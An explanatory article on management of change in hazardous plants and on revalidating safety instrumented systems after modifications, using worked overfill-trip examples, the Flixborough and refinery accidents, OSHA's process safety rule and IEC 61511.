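# Management of change and revalidation of safety functions after modifications

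## Safety functions, their verification, and the duty to manage change

Management of change (MOC) is the written procedure by which the operator of a hazardous plant describes a proposed change, reviews it for hazards, authorises it and records it before making it. The practice grew out of accidents in which a change that nobody had thought through made a sound plant dangerous. Much of it concerns safety functions, which are actions that bring a process to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specified hazard arises. Engineers check each function for particular equipment, software, settings and operating conditions, so a change to any of these may invalidate the earlier check. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they update a model they have already tested.

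### An overfill trip and the checks on it

For example, a pump might fill a storage tank with diesel. The operators normally stop the pump when the level reaches 9.5 metres, and the tank overflows at 10.5. In case they forget, the tank has an overfill trip. A sensor measures the level, a small dedicated computer (the "logic") compares the reading with a set point of 10 metres, and a valve on the inlet pipe closes if the reading is higher. The sensor, logic and valve together form a safety instrumented system (SIS), which is equipment that carries out one or more safety functions automatically.

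The trip has to stop the flow within the process safety time, which is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. If each metre of the tank holds 200 cubic metres and the pump delivers 600 cubic metres an hour, the level takes 20 minutes to rise the one metre from the normal maximum to the overflow, so the process safety time is 20 minutes. The trip acts only when the level reaches 10 metres, halfway through that rise, which leaves 10 minutes. If the logic and the valve together need six minutes to stop the flow, the margin is four minutes.

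Verification means checking that the output of each design step meets that step's requirements. Here, the specification requires the valve to close at 10 metres, so engineers check that the program does this. Validation means showing that the installed function does what the process hazard analysis (PHA) requires, which here is to stop the tank overflowing. A PHA is a team's structured study of what can go wrong in a process and which safeguards prevent it.

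A function can pass the first check and fail the second. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water main that also served for firefighting. An alarm sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could bring in another supply. When somebody shut off the main by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe kept its pressure and the alarm did not sound. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

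Even a correct design wears out, and a trip can wear out invisibly. A valve that has rusted open looks the same as a healthy valve until the day it has to close. Operators therefore run proof tests, periodic tests meant to reveal hidden faults. How much protection this buys depends on how often they test, and for a single channel (one sensor, one logic unit, one valve, no duplicates) the arithmetic is short. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing reveals except a test, and T the interval between tests. At a time t after a successful test, the chance that the channel has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance climbs in a nearly straight line from zero, just after one test, to λT, just before the next. Its average is half the peak:

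PFDavg ≈ λT / 2

PFDavg, the average probability of failure on demand, is the average chance that the function fails when the plant needs it. Suppose the sensor has 0.004 such failures a year, the logic 0.0005 and the valve 0.010. The total is 0.0145 a year, and with a yearly test PFDavg is half that, 0.00725, or about one failure in 138 demands.

Engineers sort such figures into safety integrity levels (SILs), bands of required reliability. For functions that the plant calls on rarely, each level spans a factor of ten. These are the bands in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries:

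| Level | PFDavg | Average failures on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The overfill trip falls in SIL 2. The formula assumes that λ is constant, that every test finds every hidden fault, and that repair time is negligible. It also covers only hardware failures. If somebody sets the trip at the wrong height, λ does not change, and the calculation still gives one in 138.

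### What a verification takes for granted

Now let the company store petrol in the tank instead of diesel. Nobody touches the trip.

The hazard has changed. Spilled diesel at ordinary temperatures gives off little vapour, while spilled petrol can feed a cloud that explodes, so the trip may now need a higher SIL than the one its designers aimed at. The process has also changed, which is easier to miss. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and calculate the liquid's height from its density. Diesel has a density of roughly 840 kilograms per cubic metre and petrol roughly 740. A sensor still calibrated for diesel will read 9.25 metres when petrol is spilling over the rim at 10.5 metres. The set point is 10 metres, so the trip never operates. Because the sensor is not faulty, a technician who proof-tests it by applying the pressure of 10 metres of diesel will see the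 valve close and record a pass.

Other changes are similar. If the company doubles the pumping rate, the time between set point and overflow falls from ten minutes to five, but the trip takes six. If someone raises the set point to 10.3 metres to reduce false trips, only four minutes remain even at the old rate. A new version of the logic's software might hold the last reading when it loses the sensor signal, whereas the old version closed the valve. And if the maintenance department extends the proof test interval from one year to two, then even though the parts age no faster than before, PFDavg doubles to 0.0145 and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

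People make some of these alterations without thinking of them as changes. *Maintenance error*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, lists wrongly set instrument set points, replacement items of the wrong specification and safety features left disconnected among common maintenance failures. In its *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12*, the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, accordingly asks companies to manage changes to software and control systems, materials, and inspection and testing, as well as changes to equipment.

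The usual source on how often changes of this kind cause accidents is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a British study of control systems that failed. According to *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice on FMLink, a site for facilities managers, the study covered 34 incidents and assigned each a primary cause. Inadequate specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

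These percentages correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents. With only seven attributed to changes after commissioning, the true share among all control-system failures could lie anywhere between about 10% and 37% even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, and nothing suggests that they were. The analysis is also old. The 2003 edition repeats it unchanged from 1995, although HSE maintains that the findings still apply despite advances in control technology since then. The study is good evidence that changes are a substantial cause of failures, though it does not establish an exact percentage. The order of the causes is more interesting than the numbers, because the largest group is inadequate specification, which the PFDavg formula does not account for. A change can make a specification inadequate years after the function was designed, as happened with the petrol.

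### Flixborough, 1974

The accident that made management of change a subject of its own happened at a chemical works near the village of Flixborough in the east of England, where the company Nypro made a raw material for nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through a row of six reactors at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm² (one kg/cm² is about one atmosphere). The account of what went wrong comes from the official inquiry's report, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

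On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and by the next morning they had found a crack about six feet long. Managers and engineers met and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, and restart. As far as the inquiry could tell, nobody at the meeting saw the pipe as more than "a routine plumbing job". Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the two ends of the pipe would be at different heights, but nobody noticed this.

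The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20. The engineers calculated that a 20-inch pipe would carry the flow and that, if straight, it would hold the working pressure. Because the openings were at different heights, the pipe could not be straight, so the workshop welded three lengths into a dog-leg and bolted it between two bellows, the flexible joints that let pipework expand. At working pressure the liquid pushed on these bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes. Since the two ends were out of line, this force also acted to turn the assembly and bend it at the welds. Nobody calculated these effects or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly stated that two bellows must not be used out of line without proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Scaffold poles supported the pipe from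 below, but nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways. One engineer had sketched sturdier supports, but the company never built them.

The inquiry praised the accuracy of the dimensions and the quality of the welding. The job took less than two days.

Staff then tested the new pipe for leaks by filling the plant with nitrogen at 4 kg/cm². They found a leak, rewelded the pipe, and tested again at 4 and 9 kg/cm². The plant's safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm², so the pressure could rise to that level in operation, although the pipe had been tested only to 9. The British Standard called for a test at no less than 1.3 times the design pressure, which would have meant going above 11 kg/cm². The inquiry judged that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster.

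Nobody had altered the safety valves, but once the bypass was installed they could no longer be relied on to protect the plant. Operators sometimes let the pressure drift above 8.8 during a start-up and vented the excess by hand. The inquiry saw no danger in this with the original plant, since the valves would release any serious overpressure. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts calculations by which the bellows would very probably buckle and fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The valves were set at 11.0, so they would have opened as designed, but too late to protect the weakened plant.

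The pipe held for two months, then gave way during a warm-up on Saturday 1 June. The escaping vapour exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaging 1,821 houses. The explosion also destroyed the instrument records, so the final pressure is unknown. The inquiry thought the pressure had probably returned to that morning's level, a little above 9, but conceded that a failure at such a pressure was improbable. Several experts argued that a smaller pipe nearby had burst first. The inquiry examined this theory at length and rejected it because it required a chain of improbable events, while failure of the bypass required only one.

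The Flixborough inquiry concluded that the disaster was caused by "a modification which destroyed" the integrity of a well designed and well built plant. It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain every modification to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that, after any significant modification to a pressure system holding hazardous material, a person whom the authorities recognise as competent should inspect and test the system before it goes back into use. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) regards management of change as the most widely recognised development to come out of the disaster.

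### The American rule

The United States imposed the duty later and in greater detail. The Bhopal gas release of 1984 had killed more than 2,000 people in India, and a series of explosions had followed in the United States. In November 1990 Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, to issue a chemical process safety standard with at least fourteen elements, including written procedures to manage change. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the final rule, explains why the standard contains so few technical prescriptions. OSHA's own inspection programme had warned that detailed specifications "tend to freeze technology" and might reduce the effort that companies put into safety. The agency therefore regulated how companies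 manage hazards and left engineering decisions to them.

The result is OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, section 1910.119 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (l) deals with change. It obliges employers to have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. Before any such change, the procedures must make sure that someone has addressed five things:

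- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- the authorisation requirements.

The Flixborough bypass would have fallen short of the first requirement, a technical basis for the change. There was a reason for the bypass, but the only strength calculation was for a pipe of a different shape.

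Under (l)(3), before the process or the affected part of it starts up, the employer must inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks the change affects. Under (l)(4) and (l)(5), the employer must update the process safety information and the operating procedures if the change has made them wrong. Process safety information is the plant's technical file, which includes the safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow, the design basis of the relief systems, and information on safety systems such as interlocks. An engineer who wants to know what a trip's designers assumed would look here first, so an out-of-date file makes the next review unreliable as well as the present one.

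A "replacement in kind" needs no review, and the rule defines it only as a replacement "which satisfies the design specification". Without such an exemption, a refinery would have to review even the replacement of a gasket. But the exemption relies heavily on the specification. If the specification for a level sensor gives only its range, accuracy and pipe fitting, any sensor that matches these is a replacement in kind, even if it needs a different proof test or fails in a different way. The 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England followed such a substitution.

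A modified plant must also pass a pre-startup safety review under paragraph (i). Before hazardous material goes in, the review checks that the construction matches the design, procedures are in place and adequate, training is complete, and the plant has met the requirements on management of change. Congress had asked for such reviews of all newly installed or modified equipment. For existing plants, OSHA's text is narrower and requires a review only if the modification is significant enough to alter the process safety information. A new set point outside the recorded limits would therefore require one. The rule would miss changes that nobody thinks to record, which are the ones that most need checking.

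Paragraph (e)(6) requires a team to update and revalidate the process hazard analysis (PHA) at least every five years, so that it is consistent with the current process. Updating this study is different from revalidating a safety function, which means repeating the function's validation after a change and involves going out to the tank to check whether the valve closes. A PHA revalidation can catch changes that the MOC procedure missed, but the plant might by then have run for years with a trip that no longer fits it.

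The rule does not explicitly require anyone to re-test a safety function after a change. Paragraph (j) requires inspections and tests of emergency shutdown systems, controls, alarms and interlocks, at intervals that follow manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice. The employer must record the date, the tester, the equipment and the result. The paragraph on change requires employers to address the "impact" on safety but does not specify how deep the study must go. Engineering standards use the term "impact analysis" for the study that finds which hazards, requirements and tests a change affects, but the American rule does not use it.

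The rule also does not require anyone outside the company to approve the change. The procedures must address "authorization requirements", but the employer decides who signs, at what rank, and for which sorts of change. The employer is also responsible for the compliance audit required every three years. The rule has no counterpart to the second Flixborough recommendation, which involves an inspector recognised by the authorities. There is a fair argument for this arrangement, since the people who know a plant best work in it and a large site makes far more changes than a regulator could read. The drawback is that the person who approves a change may also want the plant restarted quickly.

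The rule's scope has gaps too. Flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks are exempt if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration, so the petrol tank in the opening example could fall outside the standard. In 2001 a spark from repair work set off flammable vapour in a sulphuric acid tank at the Motiva refinery in Delaware, killing a worker. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) later recommended extending the standard to atmospheric tanks connected to a covered process.

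### Parallel duties, and the state of the rules in 2026

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a companion rule, the Risk Management Program (40 CFR part 68), which protects the public and the environment beyond the site boundary. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law firm's history of the programme, traces the requirements for its most demanding tier, Program 3, to OSHA's standard. Those requirements include a management-of-change duty worded much like OSHA's.

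In the European Union, the duty comes from the Seveso Directive, first adopted after Flixborough and the 1976 dioxin release at Seveso in Italy. The current version, from 2012, requires operators of major-hazard sites to adopt procedures for planning modifications. Before making a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must also review the site's safety documents and inform the authority of any updates. This duty to inform stops short of requiring permission.

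The American texts are being revised at very different speeds. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cut back amendments it had made two years earlier. The formal notice, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), was published on 24 February and includes the analysis of safer technologies among the provisions to be changed. The agency's summary page, EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), gives the aims as consistency, fewer duplicate requirements and less burden. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary from August, lists 14 substantive issues and describes a move towards closer alignment with OSHA's standard. Beveridge & Diamond reported that the EPA expected to issue a final rule in late 2026.

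That makes OSHA's text the one to watch. The agency has had an update of the process safety standard pending for years. OSHA listed it under long-term actions in its September 2025 regulatory agenda, and J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) shows it still there in July 2026. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* explains that "long-term" means the agency expects to take no new regulatory action within twelve months. The management-of-change paragraph of 1992 therefore remains in force as written.

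### When nobody has altered anything

Replacing a reactor with a pipe is plainly a change. Nobody had modified the Equilon oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, before a fire there killed six people on 25 November 1998. *Management of Change*, a 2001 CSB safety bulletin, reconstructs the events.

The refinery's coking unit turned heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products in tall drums, leaving a solid residue of coke. Normally, when a drum was full, operators cooled it with steam and then with water before opening it to cut out the coke. The steam also opened channels through the tarry mass, which later let the water reach the core. On 24 November a storm cut the refinery's power while one drum was about 7% full. Electricity returned after two hours, but steam took ten hours more. By then the tar in the inlet pipe had begun to set, and the operators could not get steam into the drum by the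 usual route.

They should have had a written procedure for a partly filled drum, but they did not. After a similar interruption in 1996, operators had put water into such a drum and then opened it, and a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke had poured out. The company's investigators recommended writing a procedure, but it was never finished. The supervisor in 1998 remembered the episode, ruled out water, and let the drum stand overnight. The next morning the supervisor and the operators met without an engineer to decide what to do. The bottom flange felt cool. Sensors on the outside of the drum showed about 230°F (110°C), against 800°F for a normal full drum. They concluded that the contents had cooled, injected a little steam through a hose, and opened the drum. Hot petroleum vapour rushed out from below and caught fire.

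Only the material next to the wall had cooled. The core, insulated by the material around it, was still hot enough to keep breaking down the oil and building pressure. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool on its own. The sensors still measured the wall temperature correctly, but without steam channels and water, that temperature was no longer a good guide to the temperature of the core, just as a gauge set up for diesel is unreliable when the tank holds petrol.

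The men were careful about the hazard they had foreseen, which was toxic fumes. They kept the number of people near the drum low and made the workers who removed the bolts wear breathing apparatus. The CSB concluded that a team with operating, safety and engineering experience could have prevented the fire, and that MOC policies should cover abnormal situations, changes to procedures and departures from standard operating conditions. Its conclusion about prevention rests on a calculation that any process engineer could have done beforehand, and there was no emergency to prevent anyone from doing it.

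In the bulletin's second case, a reviewed change led to an unreviewed one. The CONDEA Vista detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore switched to a different form of catalyst, a denser powder. The powder, which operators at first also overfed, was too much for the reactor's stirrer and settled as sludge that blocked the outlet. About three months after the switch, a chemist and an engineer worked out a plan to dissolve the sludge with water. They went home after the temperature reading stabilised, but the sensor was in a stagnant stretch of pipe and did not show the reactor's temperature. A shift supervisor then proposed adding a short burst of steam and left a one-line note for the night shift, which took it to mean continuous steam. The reactor exploded on 13 October 1998 and injured four people.

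The rule can work in such cases only if someone on shift recognises that a change is taking place. The CSB advises writing down safe limits for process conditions and training staff to treat a departure from them as the trigger for a review. OSHA's paragraph (l) can be read this way because it covers changes to "procedures", a word that Congress's list had not included. But the paragraph does not mention abnormal conditions, and a crew that improvises where no procedure exists can honestly believe that it has not changed a procedure.

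The paragraph does not mention staffing or organisation either. After the explosions at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers, the CSB recommended requiring a management-of-change review for organisational changes too, and the Energy Institute's guidance covers them. Flixborough was an earlier example of such a change. Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, left early in 1974, and the company had not found a successor when the fifth reactor cracked. It told the remaining engineers to call a Mr Hughes, at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, if they had problems. Hughes told the inquiry that, if anyone had asked him, he would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors before any restart.

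## How a shutdown system is re-analysed and re-tested after a change

The American rule does not specify how deeply an employer must study a change, or whether the safety function must be tested again afterwards. Companies take these details from IEC 61511, the standard that defines the reliability bands used above. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the second edition in 2016 and amended it in 2017. IEC (2026) still included this edition in a set of documents it put on sale in February, so no third edition had replaced it by then. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a new version of the parent standard, IEC 61508, is expected in early 2027.

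IEC 61511 is not a law, and the introduction to IEC (2017) gives precedence to national regulations, but regulators still rely on the standard. In Britain, major-hazard sites send HSE a safety report. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, inspectors accept a site's case on modifications if the site claims to follow clause 17 of the standard and supplies documents to prove it, including an example of its procedure in use.

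### From request to restart

The standard covers each phase in the life of an SIS in its own clause. A team studies the hazards (clause 8) and decides which protective measures will address each one (clause 9). It then writes the safety requirements specification, which records what every function must do, how quickly and how reliably (clause 10). Engineers design the equipment (clause 11), write the program (clause 12), test the system at the factory (clause 13), install it (clause 14) and validate it on site (clause 15). Clause 16 covers operation and maintenance, and clause 17 covers modification.

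Under clause 17, a competent person or team analyses the impact of each requested change. If the analysis shows that the change could affect safety, the work returns to the first phase in this sequence that the change affects, and the engineers repeat that phase and all the later ones. For example, fitting a different model of valve might mean going back to clause 11, and storing petrol instead of diesel means going back to clause 8. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), a guideline for offshore operators, sets out this procedure. The guideline has since reached its sixth revision, which Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for the Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511* describes as only a minor adjustment of the previous one.

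The next step is a functional safety assessment, a detailed review of one stage of the life cycle. The standard provides for five assessments: three during the original project, one that the company repeats periodically in operation, and one for modifications. In Chemical Processing's *Does Your Existing SIS Get the Job Done?* (2018), the safety consultant Angela Summers explains that the assessment of a modification must include an impact analysis and confirm that the modification complies with the standard. Work may start only after this assessment and formal authorisation. The engineers then re-verify each step, revalidate the function and update the records before start-up. The company also informs and trains everyone whose work the change affects.

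The first edition of IEC 61511, as quoted in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, required procedures to initiate, document, review, implement and approve changes "to the safety instrumented system" (SIS). A company could take this to mean only the sensors, logic and valves. The second edition also requires procedures for identifying changes elsewhere that alter what the SIS has to do. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives the standard's examples, which are a redesigned control system and different manning in part of the plant. The second edition keeps the exemption for replacement in kind, which covers exact duplicates and approved substitutes that require no modification of the SIS as installed. Whether a substitute is exempt therefore depends largely on who approves it.

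Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, went through the new edition clause by clause, and IEC (2020) explains the reasons for the revisions. The main clauses on change are these:

| Clause | Subject |
|---|---|
| 5.2.5.4 | Showing that existing systems are safe |
| 5.2.6.1.9 | Functional safety assessment of a modification, including impact analysis |
| 5.2.6.1.10 | Periodic functional safety assessment during operation |
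| 5.2.6.2.5 | Identifying changes elsewhere that alter the requirements on the SIS |
| 5.2.7 | Configuration management |
| 6.2.4 | Review, and possibly revalidation, after a change to an earlier phase |
| 16.3.1.4 | Proof test after a repair |
| 16.3.1.6 | Full validation and proof test after a change to the application program |
| 17.2 | Requirements for modifications |

### A bigger pump

A hypothetical storage tank has a floor area of 500 square metres. A pump fills it at 500 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises one metre an hour. A level switch 0.3 metres below the overflow starts the shutdown 18 minutes before the tank would overflow. The shutdown takes 12 minutes, mostly because a large valve closes slowly, which leaves six minutes to spare.

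The company now fits a pump that delivers 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The same 150 cubic metres of space fill in nine minutes, but the shutdown still takes 12. If the flow continues at the full rate until the valve shuts, product pours over the rim for three minutes and 50 cubic metres spill.

As with the sensor calibrated for diesel, the system would still pass a proof test. Even a complete timed test, from level switch to closed valve, would succeed. The valve takes 12 minutes to close, and the old specification might well allow 15. Re-testing against that specification will not reveal the fault, because the specification itself is wrong. Somebody has to go back to the hazard analysis and recalculate the available time.

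An impact analysis is supposed to prompt this. The Norwegian guideline lists nine matters for it to address. Five are the items in OSHA's paragraph on change, from the technical basis to the authorisation. The other four are the effect on other parts of the process, the memory available in the logic, the response time, and whether the engineers will make the change while the plant is running. For the bigger pump, response time is most likely to expose the problem. The effect on other parts of the process limits the choice of remedy, because a valve that stops a faster flow sends a stronger pressure surge back along the pipe. A quicker valve might therefore protect the tank but burst something upstream.

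The company could lower the switch instead. Keeping the six-minute margin at the new rate requires space for 18 minutes of filling, or 300 cubic metres, so the switch must be 0.6 metres below the overflow. That is closer to the level at which operators normally stop filling, so the trip will operate more often unless they learn to stop earlier. Alternatively, the company could restrict the pump. At 750 cubic metres an hour, the shutdown would finish just as the tank became full. Restoring the full six-minute margin would mean reducing the rate to 500 cubic metres an hour, which would remove the reason for buying the pump.

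### The same tank in probabilities

If the company lowers the switch and the trip is fast enough again, the trip's reliability still needs checking. The trip has two dangerous undetected failures per million hours, or 0.0175 a year. By the formula given earlier, its PFDavg with yearly tests is half of that, 0.0088, which is in SIL 2. With tests every three years, it would be 0.026, which is in SIL 1.

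The frequency of overflows also depends on the demand rate, which is how often the trip has to act. Multiplying the demand rate by PFDavg gives the expected number of overflows a year. Suppose the company's limit is 0.001 a year, or one overflow in 1,000 years.

| Proof tests | Demands a year | PFDavg | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.1 | 0.0088 | 0.00088 |
| Every three years | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.0026 |
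| Yearly | 0.2 | 0.0088 | 0.00175 |
| Every six months | 0.2 | 0.0044 | 0.00088 |

Demands could easily double after the pump change, since operators have half as long to notice a rising level and stop it. If they do, the tank will miss its target by about 75%, even though the trip is as reliable as before. A reviewer who checks only the SIL would not notice, because at 0.2 demands a year the trip needs a PFDavg of 0.005 or lower, and both that figure and the 0.0088 it achieves are in the SIL 2 band.

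The figures in the table are also valid only if a working trip prevents an overflow. While the switch was still in its old position, every demand would have ended in a spill even if the trip worked. The real overflow frequency was then the demand rate, 0.1 or 0.2 a year, which is 114 times the calculated figure.

*Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes a similar case at a small refinery, where a safety function shut down a heater when the fuel gas pressure fell. The designers had expected one demand in about 30 years and had specified SIL 1. Budget cuts later reduced servicing of a gas filter from quarterly to yearly. The gas was dirty, the filter clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. Nobody had altered the safety function, and maintenance staff had proof-tested it regularly. An auditor noticed the problem only because the maintenance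 records showed so many replacement filters.

Grone, an engineer at the automation company Schneider Electric, recalculated the requirement as SIL 3, though the article gives the new demand rate as 0.1 a year, which does not match yearly trips. A thirtyfold rise in demands requires thirty times the risk reduction, which would move the target from SIL 1 to SIL 2 or SIL 3, depending on where in the SIL 1 band it started. Either way, the function fell short of the new target, though this may not have been apparent to the operators, who had seen it work five times out of five.

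Clause 16.2.9 now requires companies to monitor the demand rate on each function and to analyse any difference between expected and actual behaviour. This monitoring can reveal large shifts in demand. If the designers had been right about the heater, the chance of five or more trips in five years would have been about one in a million. Small shifts are much harder to detect. When demands on the tank double from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, the chance of seeing at least one in five years rises from 39% to 63%, and an auditor could not distinguish that difference from luck. Companies therefore have to identify a change of this size beforehand, in the impact analysis, because otherwise it will probably go unnoticed until the tank overflows.

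### How much to test again

Engineers should at least test the changed part, but NASA's software handbook explains that this is seldom enough, because corrected code may introduce new errors or, in a system near a capacity limit, use up the remaining capacity. NASA therefore runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that worked. Engineers can select these tests by tracing each one to the modified code or requirement.

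Suppose one controller runs the overfill trips for six tanks. All six trips use the same program block, which smooths the level signal so that surface waves do not set them off. One tank trips too often, so an engineer lengthens the smoothing in the shared block, which delays all six trips by a minute. A tank with six minutes to spare is still protected, but one with only 30 seconds could overfill before its trip acts. If the engineer tests only the tank that prompted the edit, the test will pass and miss the danger to the other tanks.

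The second edition is strict about program changes. Derbyshire reports that the first edition called for a proof test after a change to the application program, the part of the software that the plant's own engineers write, whereas clause 16.3.1.6 now calls for a full validation as well. The Norwegian guideline makes an exception for limited software changes, provided that the impact analysis identifies reviews and partial tests that will show the SIL is intact. It sets a minimum for several kinds of change, of which these are three:

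| The analysis documents the effect on | New version of system software | Modified function in the program | New threshold, timer or filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process equipment under control | Review | Partial test | Partial test |
| Related process equipment | Review | Review | Review |
| Links to other software and controllers | Partial test | Partial test | Review |
| SIS hardware capacity and power | Review | None | None |
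| SIS memory and transmission capacity | Review | Review | None |
| SIS cycle and response times | Review | Review | None |
| Operator displays | Partial test | Partial test | Review |

The table's last column does not require a review of response times when a filter changes. The extra minute of smoothing in the six-tank example is a filter change, so an engineer who follows the table alone could miss the delay. A careful reader would still catch it, because the guideline's general list of nine matters includes response time.

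Some changes call for a full end-to-end test, in which the real sensor responds to a real or simulated high level and someone watches the real valve close. The clearest case is equipment whose parts have not worked together before. For well-intervention systems, which crews assemble from modules and ship between platforms, the Norwegian guideline requires an integration test whenever a module changes, and recommends a proof test of the complete system when its parts go into a new combination. A change that affects the timing of the whole chain also calls for an end-to-end test, because people can make mistakes when they add up the results of separate tests.

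An end-to-end test can also miss faults. If a pipe has two valves in series and either can stop the flow, the test will pass even with one stuck open, so the technician has to test each valve separately as well. Some functions cannot be tested completely because the test would use up the equipment. For example, the valves that cut through pipe in an emergency are normally qualified for only one cut.

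None of this works unless the engineers know what is installed, which is the purpose of configuration management (clause 5.2.7). HSE's inspectors check that a site can uniquely identify every part of its systems and can keep unauthorised items out of service. Derbyshire points to a related addition in clause 11.5.3.3. When a company has chosen a device because similar ones have served it well, it must record the revision number, and if the device changes, it must justify relying on the old experience. For example, a level sensor with new internal software may have the same name and bolts as its predecessor, but the predecessor's ten years of good service may no longer be strong evidence that the new version is reliable.

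### Who decides what is affected

Under the standard and its guidance, impact analysis sets the scope of revalidation, and engineers need not revalidate a part once they have shown that the change does not affect it. Revalidating everything after every edit would be impractical. If a controller runs 100 functions and each end-to-end test takes half a day, correcting one mislabelled alarm would require 50 working days of testing. It would also add risk, because crews usually have to override a function or stop the process to test it. The Norwegian guideline counts proof testing among the activities that need compensating measures for this reason.

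This saves a lot of work, but it makes the plant's safety depend on the quality of the analysis. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* argues that skipping the analysis for changes that look harmless is circular, because the analysis is how engineers find out whether a change is harmless. ABB supplies safety systems and has an interest in thorough procedures, but the reasoning is sound. Its example is the operators' display, which engineers tend to treat as unrelated to safety. New colours or rearranged alarms may slow an operator's response, and if the hazard analysis relied on that response, the plant has lost some of its protection.

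Suppose two analysts review the bigger pump and fill in the same form honestly. The first checks what the pump is connected to. It has no wire to the trip and shares no program with it, so under "response time" the analyst correctly writes that the trip still takes 12 minutes. The second checks the assumptions behind the trip, asks what time limit the 12 minutes must stay under, and finds the problem within a quarter of an hour.

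The rules are meant to make the second kind of review more likely. The Norwegian guideline calls for people from appropriate disciplines, and ABB wants a competent and independent person to approve the result. Primatech notes that the second edition defines process safety time as a property of the process alone. If the specification states that figure, a reviewer can see that a faster pump changes it even though the trip stays the same. These measures help only as far as reviewers use them to think. IEC warns of a "checklist mentality" in which project teams tick off documents without checking that they contain anything useful.

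A company can also make part of the judgement in advance. Los Alamos National Laboratory uses a formal software change package for set points that go outside bounds already fixed in the approved software. Somebody has presumably thought through changes within the bounds and need not do so again each time. But the bounds rest on assumptions. If an engineer had worked out how high the switch on the tank could safely go, the answer would have held only for the old pump. None of these documents reports how often impact analyses miss something, so the case for letting them set the scope rests more on necessity and good sense than on a measured record.

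### Systems older than the standard

Many plants run shutdown systems designed before these requirements existed. Clause 5.2.5.4 requires the user to determine that such equipment is "designed, maintained, inspected, tested, and operating in a safe manner". Primatech traces this wording to OSHA's process safety standard. American engineers call the provision the grandfather clause, and it spares the user from rebuilding old equipment to new design rules.

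Some owners concluded that they did not have to do anything. IEC calls this a common misunderstanding and says the clause requires at least a risk assessment, followed by an evaluation of each protective measure against the risks. Chemical Processing's earlier *Can you safely grandfather your SIS?* set out two similar steps from a technical report by the International Society of Automation: confirm that someone has worked out how much risk reduction each function must provide, then verify that an assessment shows the function provides it.

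According to Summers, an owner can no longer rely on the original design calculation and has to show from operating records that the system performs. The records include how often each function had to act, which devices failed and how, and how long each function spent under repair or switched off. A single trip yields very little of this data, so Summers suggests pooling data from instruments of similar technology, including those used for ordinary control. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, publishes procedures for recalculating failure rates and test intervals from such data.

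*SIS Design Basis Revalidation* (2014), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, lists why owners come to doubt their old systems: process changes have raised the risk, modifications have removed or undermined other protective measures, somebody has altered or ignored the testing programme, or demands on the system occur far more often than the designers assumed. In theory, management of change should have caught the modifications when they were made.

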